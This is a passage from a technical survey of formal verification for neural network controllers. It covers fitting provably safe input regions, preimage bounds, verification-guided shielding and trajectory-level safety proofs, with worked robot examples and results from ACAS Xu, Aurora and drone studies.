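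If the verifier returns "unsure", the program can treat this as a failure and try a smaller width. The box it reports is still proved safe, but it may not be the largest safe one. The true limit lies between the largest width proved safe and the smallest width with a counterexample.

### Many largest boxes

With a separate width for each input, there is usually no single largest box. Take a controller with two inputs, the front reading and the reading of the beam beside it, that drives forward whenever the two add up to more than 0.2. "Never drive forward" then holds on a box from 0 to a in the front reading and 0 to b in the other exactly when a + b ≤ 0.2. Three such boxes are:

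| Front reading | Reading beside it | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.15 | 0.0075 |
| 0 to 0.10 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 0 to 0.15 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.0075 |

None of these boxes contains another, and widening either interval in any box would break the property. There are infinitely many such boxes, one for each way of dividing 0.2 between a and b.

Bisection with equal widths finds the square box only because of the units chosen for the readings. If the second reading came in units half as large, its numbers would double, and the same search would end at 0.133 for the front reading and 0.067 for the second in the original units. When inputs are widened one at a time, the result depends on the order. A program that starts with the front reading extends it to 0.2 and then cannot widen the second.

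The square has the largest area, whatever the units. But area gives all states equal weight, and the robot may need the long, narrow box more. If obstacles up to 0.05 ahead are dangerous and the reading beside them can be almost anything, the first row is the most useful of the three.

Finding all the largest boxes is practical for two inputs. Suppose each interval can take 100 possible lengths. The program starts with the shortest interval for the first input and the longest for the second. It lengthens the first interval after each proof and shortens the second after each failure, following the edge of the safe region in at most about 200 verifier calls. With five inputs, trying every combination of four lengths and bisecting the fifth would take about 700 million calls, or 22 years at one second each.

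### Breakpoints

*Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) applies this search to any number in a property. The designer replaces the number with a variable, and the paper's tool, Reinfier, looks for breakpoints, the values at which the verdict changes between "proved" and "failed". With several variables, Reinfier steps through values of all but the last and bisects over the last.

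The variable can also be a limit in the postcondition. Suppose the output must be above 0, and the highest lower bound the verifier can prove rises during training from −5 to −2. The verdict is "failed" both times, but the breakpoints show that the controller is getting closer to meeting the requirement.

Reinfier also uses counterexamples. If a test at w = 0.08 finds a counterexample at a reading of 0.07, every width from 0.07 up must fail, so the search continues from 0.07. In the printed algorithm, the breakpoint is the last value tested, which may have failed, so a designer who wants a verified box needs to keep the last value that passed.

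Yang and colleagues tried the tool on Aurora, a neural network that controls how fast a computer sends data. One of its inputs is the ratio of packets sent to packets received. Aurora was required to lower its sending rate when delays are minimal and this ratio is between 2 and 100. The requirement failed, so they replaced the lower bound of 2 with a variable and found a breakpoint at 50.11. Half of the packets are lost at a ratio of 2, and 98% are lost at 50.11. The verifier could therefore guarantee the right reaction only when almost no packets were getting through.

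Bisection needs nested boxes. When Yang and colleagues instead moved a small box of fixed size across Aurora's inputs, they found a central zone where a robustness property held, with a zone on either side where it failed. If a bisection started from the two outer zones, the property would fail at both ends and the search would miss the central zone.

They also propose counting breakpoints to test whether a controller behaves intuitively. A controller passes if the verdict changes at most once. Aurora passed four such tests, but any controller would have passed them. In each test, raising the variable either shrank the neighbourhood or loosened the postcondition, so the verdict could change at most once.

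Yang and colleagues' method scales its training penalties by the gap between the breakpoint and the required value. The controllers it trained satisfied every property in all seven combinations of task and network, while ordinary training failed to do so in four. In a separate test on a pendulum task, adding the gap to the penalty raised the average reward over 20 runs from −151.9 to −144.8, a difference of 2.3 standard errors. Ordinary training earned −146.5, so most of the gain recovered reward lost to the penalties. Yang and colleagues measure the gap for only one parameter because the search requires so much computation.

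### Regions drawn from data

All these searches need a starting point, which *DeepSafe* takes from inputs whose correct labels are known. It groups nearby inputs into clusters and splits any cluster with mixed labels until each contains only one label. The region around a cluster's centre first extends to the furthest member. Because labels may change near the edge, *DeepSafe* then cuts the radius to the members' average distance from the centre. A verifier checks whether the network gives the cluster's label everywhere in the smaller region.

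DeepSafe shrinks the region once, before verification, so it does not search for the largest region that can be proved safe. Bisecting the radius after a failed check would be a natural addition.

For one ACAS Xu network, about 2.7 million labelled inputs produced 7,100 clusters with more than one member. The researchers checked the 40 densest, with a limit of 12 hours each:

| Result | Clusters |
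|---|---|
| Safe against every wrong advisory | 18 |
| Safe against some, undecided on the rest | 9 |
| Undecided on all | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |

The developers of ACAS Xu considered a counterexample realistic only if the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft matched those of nearby, correctly handled inputs. With these three inputs fixed, two of the six clusters passed. The published breakdown leaves out the other four.

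The proofs cover less space than the clusters do. The clustering used straight-line distance, which the verifier could not handle, so the check limited the sum of the absolute differences in the individual inputs instead. The resulting region is a diamond inside the original ball, and with five inputs it fills only about 5% of the ball's volume.

### Working backwards from the output

A program can also start from an output and compute the set of inputs that lead to it, called the preimage. For the two-beam controller, the preimage of "do not drive forward" is a triangle, which no single box can fill. Computing a preimage exactly usually takes too much computation, so most methods approximate it with either a larger set that contains it or a smaller set inside it.

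An outer approximation contains the whole preimage and possibly more, so if the output is unsafe, every input outside the approximation is proved safe. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) computes such approximations with an algorithm called INVPROP. For a chosen direction c, INVPROP computes a lower bound on c·x, the weighted sum of the inputs, over all inputs x that lead to the unsafe output. Any input for which c·x is below this bound is safe. Repeating this for several directions proves more of the input space safe.

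The size of the neighbourhood that can be proved safe depends on which directions are bounded. In the two-beam example, suppose both readings range from 0 to 1. The lowest front reading at which the controller drives forward is 0, because the other reading may be 1, so bounding the front reading alone cannot prove any neighbourhood safe. The lowest sum of the two readings at which it drives forward is 0.2, so bounding the sum recovers the whole triangle.

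To compute the bound, INVPROP has to use the information that the output is unsafe. Let g(x) be a function that is zero or negative for every input with an unsafe output. INVPROP minimises

c·x + γg(x), with γ ≥ 0,

over all inputs. For an unsafe input the added term is at most zero, so the minimum can never exceed the true lowest value of c·x. Every γ therefore gives a valid bound, and the program adjusts γ to raise it. In the example, with f and s for the two readings, g is 0.2 − f − s and c·x is f + s. With γ = 0 the minimum is 0, and with γ = 1 the two parts add up to exactly 0.2.

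In a real network, the program also needs bounds on the hidden units. Ordinary verifiers derive these from the input box, but here the box is the entire input space, so the bounds are nearly useless. INVPROP tightens them using the condition on the output, and repeats this because better bounds in one layer improve those in others. On a simple control task with position and speed as inputs, its result was over 2,500 times tighter than that of earlier work and took less than half the time to compute. For a drone with six state variables, it was 257 times tighter.

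An inner approximation contains only inputs that belong to the preimage, so for a safe output it is itself a proved region. PREMAP, which Marzari and colleagues cover in their 2026 survey, combines both kinds. They compare it with RF-ProVe, a statistical method from Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*. RF-ProVe proposes regions with a large set of randomised decision trees and refines them by drawing more samples. The table gives the share of the preimage that each method found, and the time it took:

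| Task | PREMAP | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
| Balancing a pole | 75.5% in 32 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 75.1% in 85 s | 75.6% in 59 s |
| Joining a formation of aircraft | 78.7% in 656 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

An exact method needed 6,352 seconds for the first task. RF-ProVe is faster on every task, but it has an error of 0.06% to 0.3%, while PREMAP's is zero. RF-ProVe's error is small enough for finding where a controller fails, but not for a proof.

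### Enlarging a region during operation

Regions computed in advance are often smaller than necessary because they rely on conservative bounds. In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) enlarge such a region while a drone is flying. Their method samples and shrinks, so it estimates the added region's safety rather than proving it. The original region is also based on samples.

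When the drone leaves the region, the program finds the nearest point on the region's edge and centres a ball on it. It draws 158 random states from the ball and simulates the learned controller from each. If any run fails, the program shrinks the ball until it excludes the nearest failing state, then draws new samples. If all 158 runs succeed, it accepts the ball. The learned controller keeps flying the drone only if the current state is inside the ball. Otherwise a slower, model-based planner takes over.

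Smith and colleagues state with 99.9% confidence that at most 10% of the states in an accepted ball lead to failure. This is a weak guarantee for a drone that could crash. They leave a guarantee for the whole procedure, including the repeated shrinking, to future work, but a simple argument seems to provide one. Each round uses new samples, so a ball with more than 10% failing states passes a round with a probability of at most 0.9¹⁵⁸, about 6 in 100 million. Over a hundred rounds, the probability that any such ball passes is at most about 6 in a million. The 10% still refers to states drawn at random from the ball, which may differ from the states the drone meets.

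In a simulated race against another drone, the complete system succeeded more often than every alternative across 500 starting states. None of the comparisons removed only the local refinement, so it is unclear how much the refinement contributed. The timing data suggest a modest contribution, since the program tried to refine the region in 47% of steps and fell back on the planner in 38%. Refinement therefore probably kept the learned controller in control in about 9% of steps. The computation averaged 126 milliseconds per step on the desktop computer used, which is too slow for real flight because each step lasts only 100 milliseconds.

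### Running a shield only where it is needed

A shield checks every action and replaces unsafe ones, which takes time at every step. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) switch the shield off wherever a verifier has proved the controller safe.

ε-ProVe, the sampling method described earlier, first divides the input space into boxes that are probably safe and boxes that are not. A complete verifier then checks the probably safe ones, and any that fail join the unsafe group. This leaves around 60,000 unsafe boxes in one task, too many to search at every step, so the program merges them into fewer, larger ones. Merging can add safe states to the unsafe group, but this only makes the shield run more often than necessary. During operation, the program checks whether the current state lies in an unsafe box and runs the shield if it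 does.

The experiments used two navigation tasks: Particle World, a simple two-dimensional task, and Mapless Navigation, in which a robot relies on its own sensors. Corsi and colleagues trained over 250 controllers for each and kept the best five. The Particle World controllers had no collisions in 100 test runs, yet the verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. The table gives the range over the five controllers, with running times relative to the controller alone:

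| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Running time, shield always on | 31.1 to 40 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Running time, shield only where needed | 13.1 to 21.5 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |
| Share of steps with the shield on | 28.6% to 44.5% | 1.3% to 61.7% |
| Time saved | 40.7% to 64.8% | 20.5% to 71.1% |

Verification took about two hours per controller in Particle World, on a cluster with 160 processors. Corsi and colleagues skipped it for Mapless Navigation because of the time required, so the savings there have only ε-ProVe's statistical guarantee.

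More precise regions could save more time. In Particle World, the full shield changed only about 8% of actions, but the guided version still ran in about 35% of steps. The lookup also takes time. For one Mapless Navigation controller, the shield was on in 1.3% of steps, which should have added about 5% to the running time. It added 60%, probably mostly because of the lookup.

### Does the box describe the requirement or the controller?

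A box fitted to a controller's existing behaviour describes the controller and may have little to do with what the task requires. If the two-beam controller drove forward at sums above 0.1 instead of 0.2, the search would return a smaller box, and the proof would still be valid. Even a dangerous controller usually acts correctly on some inputs, so the search nearly always finds a box to report. A large box isn't necessarily a good sign, because the controller may never move.

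This objection applies less to data-driven regions, because DeepSafe's clusters come from labelled inputs and not from the network. But the labels can also come from the trained network, in which case someone has to check them. The researchers also warn that, even with independent labels, unrepresentative data can produce a region where the cluster and the network agree but are both wrong.

The usual reply is that a designer can compare the fitted box with an independently chosen requirement, such as an interval derived from the robot's stopping distance. If the fitted box contains the required one, the controller meets the requirement. In the Aurora example, the fitted box falls far short of the required one.

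Comparing the proved box with the required box works only if the designer wrote the requirement without adjusting it to the controller, and if both boxes use the same inputs and postcondition. Even then, the search can miss a requirement that the controller meets. Suppose the two-beam robot must not drive forward when its front reading is at most 0.05 and its other reading is at most 0.15. The fitted 0.1 by 0.1 square does not contain this required box, even though the controller is safe everywhere in the box. A program should therefore verify the required box first, which takes one verifier call. If the box passes, widening one interval at a time shows the margin. If it fails, shrinking an interval shows how far the controller falls short, but an answer of "unsure" does not show a shortfall.

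The reply fails when nobody can write the requirement, as with camera images or complicated drones, which is also when a fitted box is most tempting. The box can still be useful for showing where to trust the controller. In verification-guided shielding, the designer decides what counts as unsafe, and the fitted regions only determine when the shield runs. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes writing such regions into a contract between the network and the rest of the system. The network guarantees certain outputs for inputs inside the region, and other components must handle inputs outside it.

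## From one safe decision to a safe trajectory

A proof about single decisions does not cover how a robot moves between them, so the robot can pass every such check and still crash. The remedies all add a model of the robot's motion to the proof, which changes who chooses the neighbourhood and what it contains.

### How a robot can pass every check and crash

A robot drives straight at a wall. At each step its controller selects either "forward", which keeps the speed unchanged, or "brake", which lowers it by 0.01. The top speed is 0.04 per step, on the same scale as the front reading. A verifier has proved that the controller never selects "forward" at readings up to 0.05. At all higher readings, the controller selects "forward".

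| Step | Front reading | Speed on arrival | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.04 | forward |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.04 | forward |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.04 | forward |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | brake |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | brake |
| 6 | 0 | 0.02 | collision |

The controller satisfies the property at every step, but the robot still crashes. Stopping from top speed takes 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.06, so the crash is certain once the robot makes the mistake of driving forward at 0.08, which is outside the box.

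A fast robot can also skip over a thin box in one step. If the interval ran only from 0.03 to 0.05, a robot at 0.06 would land at 0.02 without being inside it. Gaps between boxes have the same effect, as with the flat wall, which none of the three TurtleBot3 properties covered. Small errors can also add up, because the controller may correct them but the property does not require it to. If a property allows the steering to be off by half a degree per step, errors in the same direction would turn the robot by 20 degrees in 40 steps.

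### Collisions in ACAS Xu

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whether following the system's advisories prevents collisions. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that carries out each advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

Their method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the networks, so a program can run the networks on every possible input instead of bounding their outputs. The method starts from the collision states, divided into about 1.27 million small sets, and computes which states could have led to each set one second earlier. It keeps only the earlier states in which the networks give the required advisory, and repeats this until no states are left or the aircraft are so far apart that the system would not yet be active.

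The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and replaying such cases without the rounding showed that the aircraft also collide under the original networks. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder wrapped around from −π to π.

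Some of the collisions involve two aircraft at the same altitude, where only five of the 45 networks are in use. *Reluplex* had proved that all five give an alert when a fast intruder is close and head-on. These collisions occur even though that proof is still valid.

Random testing finds few collisions. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 in 1.5 million simulated encounters between aircraft at the same altitude. In 150 million encounters, they found no collision in which the aircraft's own speed exceeded 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882. When they restricted that speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they could prove the rounded system safe in 32 minutes. This doesn't prove the original system safe, but an aircraft could use the rounded system instead.

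### Covering every state with cells

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that advise an aircraft to climb or descend. It divides all states into cells and uses a verifier to find the set A(c) of advisories the network might give somewhere in cell c. A model of the aircraft then determines which cells can follow c.

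The model is random. The aircraft responds to an advisory late, for example, and after most advisories it accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time. Each cell therefore gets an upper bound P(c) on the probability of a collision. It is 1 for cells that contain a collision, and for all others

P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ · max over c′ in Cᵢ of P(c′),

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th outcome of advisory a, and Cᵢ is the set of cells that this outcome can lead to. Say an advisory leads with 80% probability to cells with bounds of 0.1 and 0.3, and with 20% probability to cells with bounds of 0 and 0.05. Its bound is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25. If the network might give a different advisory elsewhere in the cell, the higher bound counts.

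Both maxima are pessimistic, and smaller cells reduce the pessimism. The program splits a cell if the network might give several advisories in it, or if the cells that could come next have very different bounds. To save time, it first runs the network at the corners of a cell. If the advisories there differ, it splits the cell without calling the verifier, and only along the inputs where they differ. With the intruder descending at 90 feet per second, the bounds for encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft meet were:

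| Cells | Highest collision probability |
|---|---|
| 340,000 | at most 1 |
| 2.3 million | at most 0.372 |
| 8.9 million | at most 0.0305 |
| 12 million | at most 0.0268 |

The network is the same in every row. Using the smallest cell size throughout would have required 236 million cells. For intruders at any vertical speed, the bound was 0.0605, which took about ten days to compute on nine processor cores. This 6% is an upper limit on the chance of collision from the worst starting state, with a pilot who often reacts wrongly.

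Here, the designer specifies what counts as a collision and the cells leave no gaps, so nobody has to guess which states are dangerous. The main obstacle is again the number of cells. These networks have only four inputs, and Katz and colleagues do not expect the method to work for inputs such as images.

### Following a box through time

A program can save work by following only the states that the machine can reach from a given starting set. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines the reachable states at time t as all the states that runs from the starting set can be in then. Exact sets usually take too much computation to find, so the program bounds the controller's actions over the starting box, applies the model of the motion, and draws a new box around all possible results. It then repeats this from the new box. If no box touches an unsafe state within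 K steps, every run from the starting box is safe for K steps.

The designer now chooses a box of starting states, and the program computes every later box. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports reachability-based proofs for two simplified systems modelled on the ACAS X family. Excess width in one box carries over into the next. If every step made the box 5% wider than necessary and these errors compounded with nothing to shrink the box, it would be about 11 times as wide as it should be after 50 steps.

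Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, therefore train the controller to be easy to verify. They split the starting box into a grid, mainly along inputs that matter for safety, such as position and angle. They first train for a proof over one step, then two, and so on up to K. At each stage, they penalise the controller for cells whose computed boxes touch unsafe states. They also keep a list of cells whose boxes came close to unsafe states, so that later training does not undo earlier proofs. If some cells still fail at the end, they train additional controllers for them, and the machine's starting state determines which controller is used.

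The table gives the number of steps for which a verifier could prove safety from the entire starting box:

| Task | Wu and colleagues | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a car in its lane | 80 | 8 |
| Driving among moving obstacles | 50 | 13 |
| Drone in two dimensions, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 |
| Drone in two dimensions, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 15 | 4 |

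An episode lasts 500 steps, so the proofs cover between 3% and 16% of it. Wu and colleagues also sampled ten million starting states and found no failure over a full episode in any task. Making the controllers safe reduced their reward only slightly, except in lane keeping, where the controller earned 214 and the best alternative 383. All the proofs assume that a neural network describes the machine's motion exactly, so they don't account for any error in that network.

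### Sets that trajectories never leave

A proof for K steps does not cover step K + 1. To cover all future steps, a program has to find an invariant set, which contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and which the machine cannot leave in one step. If the machine is in the set now, it will still be there after the next step, and therefore after every later step.

In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) look for such sets by computing the reachable states step by step until a step adds no new states. Whether this happens depends on the shape of the sets. One of their tasks is cruise control, in which a car follows another driving at a constant 28 metres per second.

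Boxes fail here because they don't record how the two positions are related. If the follower always stays 20 metres behind and the leader is between 100 and 130 metres along the road, then the follower is between 80 and 110. The box around these states also contains the state with the leader at 100 and the follower at 110, which is a crash.

Octagons, which also limit sums and differences of two inputs, can limit the gap between the cars. But they also limit each car's position, and since both cars keep moving down the road, every step adds new states. Bacci and colleagues therefore chose a shape that limits the gap and the difference in speed but not the cars' positions on the road, which allows the computation to finish.

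This gave a proof within five minutes for 20 of 22 cruise controllers. With errors of up to 0.05 in the observed gap and speed, it did so for only 5. In the pole-balancing task, boxes and octagons over all the inputs failed for every controller. A shape that limits only the pole's angle and its rate of change worked for three of six at the usual time step. The unproved controllers may still be safe. For a simulated bouncing ball, ordinary boxes were enough for all 11 controllers.

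The designer must choose which combinations of inputs the set should limit. The program then computes the limits, but Bacci and colleagues still had to design the shapes for cruise control and pole balancing by hand.

### Deriving the property from a safety proof

A designer can also use an invariant set to choose which single-step property to check. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method that starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions for each state. The designer proves, without involving a neural network, that a machine that takes only permitted actions stays safe for an unlimited time. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proving statements about systems that combine step-by-step decisions with continuous motion.

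The robot at the wall is simple enough to do this by hand. Let d be its front reading and n its speed, both in hundredths. Braking to a stop covers

(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2,

so the robot can still stop if d > n(n − 1)/2. These states form the invariant set. The envelope always permits braking, and permits "forward" only if d > n(n + 1)/2.

Both actions keep the robot in the set. Driving forward leaves the speed unchanged and reduces d by n, which leaves more than n(n + 1)/2 − n = n(n − 1)/2. Braking lowers the speed to n − 1 and reduces d by n − 1, which leaves more than (n − 1)(n − 2)/2, the distance needed to stop from the new speed. A robot that has stopped stays where it is. Since d is above zero everywhere in the set, the robot never reaches the wall.

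The property for the network follows directly: in every state of the invariant set, it must choose a permitted action. For this robot, that means never selecting "forward" in these neighbourhoods:

| Speed | Front reading |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | above 0, up to 0.01 |
| 0.02 | above 0.01, up to 0.03 |
| 0.03 | above 0.03, up to 0.06 |
| 0.04 | above 0.06, up to 0.10 |

At top speed, the neighbourhood does not overlap the original interval of readings from 0 to 0.05, which contained only states where a crash was already certain. The controller in the first example breaks the new property at step 3, when it drives forward at 0.08.

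Teuber and colleagues proved in general that if a sound verifier finds no state in the invariant set where the network leaves the envelope, the safety proof carries over to the network. The verifier still checks one decision at a time, but the result holds for unlimited time. They demonstrated the method on cruise control, steering under uncertainty and vertical aircraft collision avoidance. In the aircraft task, they proved some scenarios safe and, for others, listed the regions with counterexamples.

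The method needs a proved envelope, which can come from the control literature, from a designer working with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, or from a program that generates envelopes. It also needs a model that matches the real machine. In Teuber and colleagues' cruise-control example, the car in front drives at constant speed, so the proof does not apply if that car brakes. The network also has to receive every quantity the envelope refers to, or the designer has to assume the worst-case value for any that are missing. If the robot at the wall could not sense its own speed, the property would have to forbid "forward" at every reading up to 0.10.

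The neighbourhoods are also rarely boxes. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so when speed is continuous, the edge of the set is a curve. Most verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues wrote a program, Mosaic, that breaks a nonlinear condition into linear pieces for an ordinary verifier and then checks possible counterexamples against the exact curve. Their implementation handles ReLU networks.

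If a network fails the check, the envelope's safety proof does not cover it. The network may still be safe, because an envelope can forbid safe actions.

### Controllers that read images

An envelope describes distances and speeds, but a camera outputs pixels. A box around an image captures noise rather than real changes in the scene. If a white stripe one pixel wide moves one pixel to the right, a box that contains both pictures must let every pixel in two columns vary independently between dark and white. Nearly all the images in this box show a ragged smear, and the box excludes the picture in which the stripe has moved two pixels.

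In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a wing camera. After downsampling, each image has 8 × 16 = 128 pixels. Splitting every pixel's range in half just once would produce 2¹²⁸ cells, about 3 × 10³⁸.

A second network, a generator trained on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, draws the runway as the camera would see it. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, the aircraft's heading error and two variables for other differences, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input gives a single network with four inputs, and a box over these inputs describes a set of runway scenes.

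Katz and colleagues divided position and heading into 16,384 cells and computed the range of steering angles in each. They could then prove that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it, provided the heading error is reasonably small. If that error is at most 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a zone near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. The training images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day for later work. One version of the generator seemed to produce only the gaps between the centreline dashes. A proof using that version would have omitted part of the runway, and the four intervals would not have revealed the omission. To detect such omissions, Katz and colleagues computed how far each training image was from the closest image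 the generator could produce. This test is useful, but it can't detect scenes that are also missing from the training images.

### A small glider at the limit of current tools

*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* shows that these methods can be hard to apply even to a tiny network. The drone is a few centimetres across, imitates a gliding seed and steers by shifting its centre of mass. Its controller takes six state variables as input and has 11 hidden units. The researchers wanted to prove that, from any starting state, the drone eventually comes close to a sloping target line and stays close to it.

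Neither of their tools could check this. Marabou, the verifier also used in the parking study, cannot handle the equations of motion, and CORA, a reachability tool, cannot handle unlimited time. So they used Marabou to check single decisions and CORA to check short flights.

One single-step property required the controller to pitch the drone down whenever it was more than a given distance above the line. This neighbourhood is not a box, because its edge depends on two inputs together, and not every verifier accepts such a condition. The controller produced by ordinary training satisfied the property only from a distance of 46 units, and the best controller from the other training methods did so from 27. Horizontal positions in the training data span about 41 units, and the researchers call regions this wide useless in practice.

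The flights gave a better result, but for a much smaller set of states. The drone was provably within 2 units of the line after 20 seconds with a controller trained to resist disturbances, but not with the ordinary one. For this proof, the researchers had to simplify the aerodynamics, split the starting set and advance in steps of 0.01 seconds, and some computations took over eight hours. The starting height could vary from 1.43 to 4.29, but the other five variables had exact values, so the proof doesn't cover a drone released with a slightly different pitch or speed. When the researchers gave more than one variable an interval, the computed sets grew until the program crashed.
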